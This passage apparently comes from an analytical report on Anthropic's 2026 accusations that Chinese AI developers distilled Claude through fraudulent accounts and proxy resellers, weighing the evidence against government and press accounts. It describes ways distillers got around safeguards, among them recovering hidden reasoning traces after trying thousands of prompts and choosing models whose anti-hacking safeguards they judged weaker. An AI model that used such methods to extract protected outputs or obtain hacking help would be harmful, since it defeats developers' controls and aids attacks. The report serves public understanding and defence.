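Governments may know about spying and keep it classified, since announcing it can reveal how they found out. Disclosure can also take years. The hacking campaign that prosecutors described in 2021 had ended in 2018. In the meantime, people can wrongly conclude that spying has stopped. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain, and the security company FireEye then reported that compromises by Chinese groups had fallen from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at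 the time that the hackers might only have become stealthier. Later American indictments covered hacking that had continued after the agreement.

A rough calculation shows how little silence should change anyone's estimate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen secrets from a particular lab, and that one such theft in five becomes public. (Both numbers are invented.) If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls only slightly:

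$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

If three thefts in five became public, the same lack of public reports would lower the probability of theft to about 29%. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence that model weights haven't been stolen than that algorithmic secrets haven't, because theft of algorithmic secrets is harder to notice.

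The calculation also shows that an absence of cases can never raise the estimate. McMaster's complaint that American counterintelligence has lagged behind the threat is a good reason to discount that absence, but it gives no reason to think that a theft has happened. Anyone who treats each year without a case as proof that the spies are stealthy has stopped letting evidence count against the claim.

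### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

American AI labs employ many researchers who were born in China, and suspicion of spying inside the labs falls mostly on them. The main evidence that this can lead to injustice comes from the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department began in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. According to UPI, prosecutors charged dozens of professors and professionals under it and later dropped some of the cases. One professor, Anming Hu, went to trial, and in 2021 a judge acquitted him on every charge, in a ruling reproduced in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The department closed the programme in February 2022 after criticism that it was biased, but continued to prosecute corporate espionage. Zheng was convicted the following month.

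The Ding case raised the same worry. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that at a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He made no finding of discrimination, however, and let the case go ahead. After the trial, Ding argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the prosecutors' reasons for removing them credible and unrelated to race. Bias may have influenced the decision to charge Ding with espionage, but that would not make him innocent of the theft.

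Selective investigation also distorts estimates of who steals secrets. If security teams watch Chinese employees more closely than others, they will catch more thieves among them and miss more elsewhere, and the resulting cases will seem to justify the extra scrutiny. Even accurate statistics would reveal little about any one person. Suppose that 5,000 Chinese-born researchers work at American labs, and that five of them are the only people stealing secrets. Every thief would be Chinese-born, but 99.9% of the Chinese-born researchers would be innocent. A lab that acted on origin alone would be wrong about nearly everyone it suspected, and would give good researchers a reason to leave, perhaps for a Chinese competitor.

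Feith recommended that labs look at privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties. Ding held a senior role at one Chinese company, ran another, and uploaded files to a personal account, and a colleague scanned his badge. Google could have found and acted on any of these without knowing where he was born.

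## What does Anthropic say Chinese developers did with Claude?

In February, June and September 2026, Anthropic accused a total of seven Chinese developers of training models on Claude's outputs without permission, and it gave a count of exchanges for most of them. The counts are Anthropic's own, as are the conclusions about who sent the requests and why. After the September accusations, Moonshot declined to comment, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, and Chinese officials accused Anthropic of distorting the facts, according to *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統* (2026), an article by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk based on Bloomberg's reporting.

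### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted.

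All three wanted Claude's coding ability and its skill at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. MiniMax concentrated on these abilities. Anthropic noticed its campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could follow the process from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try new models, so the switch alone is weak evidence of distillation. But it suggests that MiniMax could easily switch to distilling a different model, and that a rival would start collecting training data from a newer Claude model almost as soon as it went on sale.

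Moonshot sought a broader range of Claude's abilities, including coding, agentic work, data analysis, interpreting images, and operating a computer through its screen. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the requests harder to recognise as one operation. Later it focused on trying to extract or reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its 150,000 exchanges were fifteen times the number of prompts Jiang used to train a student model. Besides the grading and written-out reasoning described earlier, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, Communist Party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to help its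 models censor, though the task hardly needs a frontier model.

Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Anthropic said it became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

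### The letter about Alibaba

The June accusation became public through press reports. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had written on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI. Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, gives a longer list of recipients that includes several senators and White House officials.

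Anthropic said in the letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known distillation attack on the company. It said the operators had sought Claude's abilities in software engineering, agentic reasoning and long tasks.

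If the 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, each account would have made about 26 a day. Someone using Claude to write software can send that many in an hour, because each step the model takes may be a separate request. Anthropic probably banned accounts as it found them, so the active ones must have been busier than the average. Even so, an operator would want so many accounts because dividing the load among them can keep the volume from any one account from looking unusual.

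In the letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to make it easier for American labs to share information about threats, to "close loopholes" that give Chinese labs access to advanced American chips, and to penalise the labs responsible for distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. To make sharing easier, Anthropic wanted the government to clarify its antitrust guidelines so that rival American companies could exchange more information about distillers without fear of prosecution for collusion.

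Anthropic argued that the matter was urgent because Alibaba's campaign came after the White House had warned Chinese companies about distillation in April. It also said that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. In its September report, however, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the general public cannot use. The June warning must therefore have been about Chinese developers narrowing the gap by training on weaker Claude models.

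### The seven accusations of September

By September Anthropic had added four companies to its list: Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, develops the GLM models. Xiaomi is best known for its phones and SenseTime for facial recognition, but both also develop AI models. The table gives Anthropic's figures from all three disclosures. The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as a full 92 days.

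| Disclosed | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic says the developer was after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown | Agentic coding and tool use |
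| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces to train its Qwen models; help with AI research |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answers to pass to its customers; reasoning traces |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answers to pass to its customers; reasoning traces |
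| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces; grading and cleaning of training data; hacking skills |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Training data made from its customers' conversations |
| September | SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Transcripts bought from data vendors; help with building its training pipeline |
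| September | MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Exchanges from a resale service it allegedly owns |

The September totals are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. Alibaba's campaign was more than twelve times the size of DeepSeek's in total, but less than twice the size by daily average. Anthropic did not explain why it counted DeepSeek's traffic for only 14 days. The daily average exaggerates DeepSeek's usual activity if those were its busiest two weeks, and the total is too low if DeepSeek kept up that pace for longer than Anthropic measured.

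Daily averages can vary greatly depending on which days are counted. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June. If those ten days are among the 17 in the table, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day over the ten and about 60,000 a day over the other seven.

The exchanges also served different purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in those ten days to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, so there were far fewer new training examples than exchanges. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were requests from its own customers, and Xiaomi used some of its exchanges to have Claude judge the quality of answers.

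Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July as in its whole February disclosure. Whatever period the February disclosure covered, either DeepSeek must have been using Claude far more than before, or Anthropic had become far better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic. Both may have happened, since Anthropic strengthened its detection systems during the year.

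### How 28.8 million became 151 million

Alibaba's June and September totals can't be added together. The first covers 22 April to 5 June and the second covers May to July, so they overlap by 36 days.

They are also hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place on or after 1 May, Alibaba would still have needed another 122 million between 6 June and 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the average rate in the letter. The September report gives a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so Alibaba would have had to average almost three quarters of its peak for eight weeks.

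The campaign may have grown after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic may later have traced more traffic to Alibaba for weeks it had already counted. Its description of the accounts fits either explanation. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used two main pools of accounts, and that when it banned the first, of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic may not yet have connected the second pool with Alibaba in June, or Alibaba may have used it much more heavily afterwards. The letter's figure of almost 25,000 accounts doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic did not give the size of the second pool.

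At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent the requests, an average of up to about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. In June the average had been 26. By the peak, Alibaba was either less worried about hiding or had fewer accounts left to share the load.

Anthropic said that Alibaba collected reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. It also said that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, create practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and research new model designs. These other uses still broke the ban on Chinese-owned users, but they were closer to using Claude for engineering work than to copying it. They gave Alibaba working code and research help, which it could have sought from any capable model.

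### The pursuit of hidden reasoning

The September report focused much more on reasoning traces than the February one. Anthropic's systems normally return only a summary of Claude's reasoning, or a coded reference to it. The DeepSeek prompts that Anthropic described in February could produce only reconstructions of that reasoning. In September, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had found a way around its controls and recovered full traces. If so, the two companies had moved from training on reconstructions to training on Claude's actual reasoning.

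Anthropic also said that one developer, which it did not name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each designed to draw out Claude's reasoning in a different way. Most failed, but the developer then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against an opponent who can easily try thousands of times and repeat whatever succeeds. Anthropic has since tightened its controls.

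Zhipu also collected traces from Opus 4.8, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it sought to develop hacking skills as well. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into exercises in which a model has to break into a prepared system, then collected solutions from another American developer's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the results.

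Zhipu had first tried to get this material from Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Anthropic said the employees then chose Opus 4.6 and the rival company's model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The account reflects well on Fable, but in it Anthropic also admits that it was still selling an older Claude model with safeguards that Zhipu could work with.

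### Resellers and second-hand transcripts

The developers mostly reached Claude through proxy services, known in the trade as "transfer stations". To keep enough accounts open, their operators use false identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) stolen from legitimate businesses.

Such a service is hard to shut down because its operators replace banned accounts with new ones and spread traffic between Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms that sell Claude. In February Anthropic said that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and had mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

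One such customer, according to Anthropic, was a Chinese app studio that used resellers to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. Chinese developers also share reseller networks. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of accounts in a disclosure therefore reflects the size of the reseller at least as much as that of the developer's operation, and Anthropic has to separate the customers' requests before it can count them.

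The operator of a proxy service handles every request and answer, so it can earn money a second time by saving and selling them, usually without the user's knowledge. As training data, real conversations have an advantage over invented prompts because they contain the tasks people actually need help with, along with their confusing instructions and changes of mind.

Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps or services, which had logged what they typed. Anthropic did not say how many transcripts SenseTime had bought, and it might not be able to count them, because the original requests came from ordinary users at different times and may not have involved any SenseTime account. Banning SenseTime from Claude would not stop such purchases.

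Anthropic said that SenseTime did use Claude directly to write the software for its distillation pipeline, and then to launch and monitor the training runs. That may be how Anthropic learned about the transcripts. It would also make the accusation stronger than one based on request patterns, because Anthropic could have read the code that prepared the data.

MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service. Anthropic said that MiniMax runs it through a shell company that does not disclose who owns it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations with American models for training.

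The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than for most of the others. A company that hides its ownership of a reseller and leaves its own products off the list clearly doesn't want customers to make the connection. But MiniMax could have wanted the income from reselling Claude in China. Anthropic did not name the shell company or say that it had seen MiniMax training on conversations from the service.

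### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

In its September report, Anthropic accused two Chinese companies of selling Claude's output to their customers as the output of their own models. It said that over one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude, mostly to Opus models, and showed the users Claude's answers. Moonshot sent the requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

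This traffic was probably a small part of Moonshot's total. At 30,000 requests a day, it would be about an eighth of the average of 250,000 daily exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company between May and July. Anthropic mentioned the ten days as one instance and did not say how often this happened or what share of Kimi's users it affected.

DeepSeek was more selective. Anthropic said that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of coding tools, which let a model read files, edit them and run commands, and forwarded some of those tools' users' requests to Opus. Some coding tools work with models from several companies. One of the tools DeepSeek looked for was Anthropic's own Claude Code, so a programmer who had deliberately connected Claude Code to a DeepSeek model could still have ended up using Claude.

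Anthropic says both companies wanted the exchanges as training data. Programmers' requests are especially useful for this because they often involve long tasks with many steps. But forwarding requests also gives customers better answers, which makes the company's product look better than it is, and saves the company from running its own model on scarce chips. Anthropic's records could show where the requests came from and what happened to some of the answers, but they are less useful for determining which benefit mattered most to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

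Xiaomi allegedly did something similar with saved conversations. It allegedly used more than 1,500 accounts to run its customers' past conversations with its own MiMo models through Claude, producing training data. Anthropic found no sign that the customers received Claude's answers. Many of the conversations came through routing services, which give programmers access to many companies' models from one account and have many users in the United States and Europe.

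Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and then extended it, to gather conversations for this purpose. The only evidence it gave was that most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Free trials are normal in the industry, and Xiaomi may have decided to use the conversations only after collecting them.

### Whose secrets reached Anthropic

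When a company forwards a customer's request to Claude, Anthropic receives whatever the customer wrote. Anthropic said that one Kimi user, whom it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, revealed working passwords and private code belonging to several major Chinese businesses.

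DeepSeek's customers exposed the same kind of material. An employee of a Chinese technology company asked for help analysing internal documents that contained the full specifications and aims of the company's flagship AI programme. One of the engineers building a case-management system for a city police force made a tool that uses people's national identity numbers to compare their movements with police records. An IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

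The Xiaomi conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic said it had no indication that Americans were among them, but pointed out that many people in the United States and Europe use the routing services that carried the conversations.

In its summary, Anthropic said that the developers had rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission, but it was less certain in its detailed account. There it said that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Anthropic thought the practices likely broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service.

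Here Chinese companies had given Chinese military, police and commercial information to an American company, whereas Anthropic usually warns about American secrets going to China. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities where it thinks this appropriate, so officials in Beijing had good reason to worry about who else might receive the information.

They appear to have acted on that worry within two weeks. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the rerouted requests. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026), a summary of that report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, says that officials visited the companies' offices and interviewed senior executives and staff to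 establish how serious any breach of China's data security laws might be.

The regulator is concerned about what the two companies may have sent to the United States, not what they took from Claude. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests, and *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's much larger campaign is not the focus of the investigation.

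## Who has confirmed or disputed the distillation claims?

Every count in Anthropic's disclosures depends on its judgment about who sent the requests. The accounts it attributed to Alibaba did not carry the company's name. According to Anthropic, the first pool of these accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. Anthropic therefore had to link the accounts to Alibaba using evidence the operators had failed to hide.

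### How Anthropic traces requests to a company

Anthropic described its methods most fully in its February announcement, where it claimed high confidence in all three attributions. Most of the evidence came from its own records, though it said that in some cases other companies in the industry had seen the same operators on their platforms. It did not name those companies.

Anthropic compared the accounts' IP addresses, which identify the internet connections they used. If hundreds of accounts share a few addresses, one operator probably runs them. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic saw in the DeepSeek traffic, also suggest a single operator. But that operator may be a reseller with many customers, so this evidence is more useful for grouping accounts than for identifying the company that benefits.

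Anthropic relied on request metadata to identify individuals. This is the information sent with a request besides its text, such as the sending software or a user identifier. Anthropic said the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This is the most incriminating evidence in the February announcement, but its strength depends on details Anthropic left out. A work email address would be close to proof, while a username resembling one on a researcher's public profile would be much weaker evidence.

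For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with that company's published product plans. This adds little evidence by itself, because a developer that releases a new model every few months will usually have a launch close to any burst of traffic.

Some of the September findings seem to come from the content of the requests, which is better evidence of purpose than traffic volumes. Anthropic said that Alibaba's system added the same fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. It also said Zhipu's employees switched models expressly because they thought the safeguards on the others were weaker. Anthropic could not have learned that motive from traffic volumes. The simplest explanation is that the employees wrote it down in material they gave Claude, though Anthropic did not say so.

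Outsiders can check almost none of Anthropic's distillation claims because the company has not published its logs or account records. Publishing them would expose personal data, and a full account of its detection methods would show distillers what to hide. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that operators already strip identifying information from their requests before sending them.

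Still, Anthropic published more detail on other cases in the same September report. For the network of fake dating apps, it listed web domains, a server address and app package names so that other companies could check their own records for them. It gave no such list for any distillation case and did not name MiniMax's alleged shell company. It could also let independent auditors examine the logs in confidence, which would protect both the users and the methods.

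Researchers who study distillation have the same difficulty. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues had to rely on "the little information that is publicly known" to judge whether their experiments resembled the real campaigns.

Anthropic's phrase "high confidence" comes from intelligence work, where it describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean certainty. Anthropic didn't attach a probability to the phrase or give an error rate for its methods.

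### Other explanations for the traffic

People in China use Claude through resellers for many purposes, and from the outside a busy reseller looks a lot like a distiller. The signs of distillation that American agencies published in September include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and pools of accounts that behave alike. A reseller serving a few hundred programmers would show all three.

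High volume and repetitive prompts are not enough to identify a distiller, as two cases elsewhere in Anthropic's September report show. One account, which Anthropic investigated over a grant application for virus research, turned out to be a reseller's relay. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The dating-app studio was not training a model, but it sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is roughly 170,000 a day, close to Zhipu's average of 200,000 and far above Xiaomi's 20,000.

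A developer might also send Claude many requests to compare it with the developer's own model. A hypothetical test of 500 software tasks, with 50 steps per task and six attempts at each, would take 150,000 exchanges, the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Benchmarking would also explain some of the grading requests, since developers often use a strong model to score a weaker one. It would not explain why DeepSeek asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. It also could not plausibly explain Alibaba's total, which would be enough to run the same test a thousand times.

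Ordinary engineering work could explain more of Alibaba's traffic. If 20,000 engineers each sent 80 requests a day through a programming tool, they would match Alibaba's daily average of 1.6 million. Anthropic said that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal systems, but it presented all 151 million exchanges as the scale of the distillation and did not say how many included the instruction to write out reasoning. Requests with that instruction are good evidence of distillation, but the rest could be evidence only that Alibaba's staff used a product they were not allowed to buy.

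The third possibility is that data vendors harvest Claude's answers on their own initiative and sell them to any buyer. A reseller handles every request, so it could add an instruction, unknown to its customers, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. The fixed prompt would then identify a harvester but not who bought the data. Anthropic accepts that this trade exists, since it accused SenseTime of buying such data. This possibility weakens attributions that depend on shared accounts much more than those in which metadata led to a developer's own staff or the developer used Claude to build the system that processed the data.

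These doubts affect Anthropic's traffic counts more than its identification of the companies. If a fifth of the traffic it assigned to Alibaba came from other customers of the same resellers, Alibaba's total would fall from 151 million to about 121 million, and it would still be the largest distiller on the list. Accusing a company that wasn't involved would take a different kind of mistake, which is most likely where the evidence is weakest, as with MiniMax's alleged shell company.

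### What other American companies reported

OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month as Anthropic. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, and had evaded OpenAI's restrictions by using third-party routers that hid the source of their requests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, quotes the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. It adds that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

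OpenAI's memo is independent in one important way, because it describes what OpenAI knew about its own service. If both companies are right, DeepSeek used the same methods against two suppliers, which makes an error in Anthropic's identification less likely. But the memo covers only one of the companies Anthropic accused and can't confirm how many exchanges took place with Claude. Microsoft's observation is not fully independent of OpenAI's, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and hosts its models.

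Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that it had seen attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities and that such attacks had increased over the previous year. This supports the general claim that distillers target the leading American models. Just Security does not report that Google identified any of the companies Anthropic named, so Google's report is weak support for Anthropic's attributions.

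The Frontier Model Forum's brief does not independently confirm the claims, because Anthropic co-founded the Forum and the brief contains no company names, countries or counts. Its most useful warning, which arguably favours the accused, is that each of the common ways of extracting reasoning from a model also has harmless uses, which makes distillation hard to detect.

The American companies have also become less independent of one another. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against Chinese distillers. Cooperation should help them detect distillation, since a reseller that moves between suppliers leaves traces with each. But if one company identifies an operator and tells the other two,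 later accusations from all three may depend on that one identification.

### The American government's accusation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic had not accused StepFun.

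Officials had already made broader accusations in the April White House memo and a State Department cable. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The September advisory was far more specific. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describe what the agencies alleged about each company. The table compares these allegations with Anthropic's account.

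| Company | What the agencies alleged | Comparison with Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to train R1 and V3 | Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, and counted exchanges with Claude only |
| Moonshot | Extraction from 18 American models since mid-2025, including Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 | Anthropic described traffic mostly to Opus models |
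| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen | Anthropic's figures cover April to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Extraction from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model | Includes a detail that Anthropic published in February |
| StepFun | Extraction from Claude and GPT-5 models in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not accused by Anthropic |
| Zhipu | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 | Close match |
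| Xiaomi, SenseTime | Not named | Accused by Anthropic two days later |

The two accounts agree most closely on Zhipu. Anthropic said Zhipu had taken reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 and answers from another American developer's best model, and the agencies named the same Claude model along with GPT-5.5. The advisory came out first, so the agencies did not copy Anthropic's public report, but they could have received the information privately because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

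The agencies seem to have used some of Anthropic's earlier findings. Anthropic had announced in February that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the agencies repeated this. They also described prompts that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, another detail Anthropic gave in February. The agencies therefore probably don't independently confirm these details.

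Other details from the agencies do not appear in Anthropic's disclosures. The agencies said that StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts, that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, and that the Chinese companies test the answers they receive for tampering by suppliers. Some of this sounds like inside knowledge of the companies, which the NSA can get in ways that Anthropic cannot. It could equally have come from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The agencies published too little about their sources for an outsider to tell.

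The government's account of Alibaba does not confirm Anthropic's, because the agencies described distillation in late 2025, months before the campaign that Anthropic reported to the senators. If the agencies are right, Alibaba was already distilling Claude when Anthropic made its February announcement, which did not mention the company. This makes Anthropic's later accusation more believable, but it does not verify the figures of 28.8 million or 151 million exchanges.

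The accounts of Moonshot are harder to reconcile. The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5. Two days later, Anthropic said that only one of the misuse cases in its report involved Fable, and the only Fable case it described was Zhipu's abandoned attempt. Anthropic was presenting selected cases, so it may have omitted Moonshot's use of Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, or they may be wrong.

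DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the models it allegedly distilled to train them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. The allegation makes sense if the agencies meant the updates that DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. But the agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, and of the allegedly distilled models, only some GPT-4 variants were available early enough to affect it.

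The agencies said the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the companies. In CyberScoop's reading, Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* judged that the advisory put more evidence behind the earlier complaints. Chen and Li (2026), reporting on the Chinese response for Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, wrote that the advisory "provided no evidence". Other American suppliers can compare its specific allegations about companies, models and techniques with their own records. Everyone else has only a more detailed statement from people who have seen the evidence, which remains private.

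### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026 Reuters published the most independent evidence so far. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, job notices and government documents, and concluded that distilling American models is common in Chinese industry and that officials encourage it. This investigation is the source for the experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba described earlier.

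Reuters reached this conclusion from documents that Chinese researchers, companies and officials wrote for their own purposes, without needing Anthropic's logs or an intelligence agency's sources. Other people can read many of these documents and check Reuters' interpretation. Researchers who state in a paper that they trained a model on answers from OpenAI's o1 are describing their own work. They had no reason to invent this and, given OpenAI's restrictions, some reason to leave it out.

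Papers are the best evidence among these documents because they usually name the teacher model and describe how the authors used its answers. A patent describes a method that its applicant wants to own, whether or not anyone uses it. A job notice can show that a company wants people who know how to distil models, but developers also need that skill to shrink their own models, so a notice is stronger evidence if it mentions American models. Government documents show what officials want companies to do, which may differ from what companies do. The conclusion is persuasive because these different kinds of documents all support it.

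The review makes it much harder to argue that Chinese developers had no need of American outputs and that the American labs were explaining away strong competitors, because Alibaba's own researchers have described using OpenAI's models to generate and score training material. The former Alibaba engineer who spoke to Reuters said the practice was a matter of cost, a motive that would apply to Claude as much as to GPT.

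The published research does much less to support Anthropic's particular accusations. The Shanghai and Alibaba experiments used OpenAI's models, not Claude. The Shanghai experiment was also tiny. Anthropic attributed about 14,000 times as many exchanges to Alibaba over three months as the Shanghai team had training examples. A researcher who translates a few thousand answers for a paper is distilling, but that is poor evidence that a company is running thousands of fraudulent accounts to do the same. Papers also seldom explain how researchers got access to a model, so they provide little evidence about fake identities or stolen payment cards.

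The 300 documents also can't show what share of Chinese developers distil American models. Reporters looking for distillation will naturally collect documents that mention it, and Chinese researchers publish many thousands of AI papers every year. "Common" is a fair description if examples turn up across many companies and universities, but showing that distillation is more common in China than elsewhere would take a similar search of American and European papers. Stanford researchers used a similar form of distillation to make Alpaca in 2023.

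Published documents probably understate how much covert distillation takes place, because companies publish only work they are comfortable discussing. The documents also give too much weight to small academic projects, which commercial developers may never have used.

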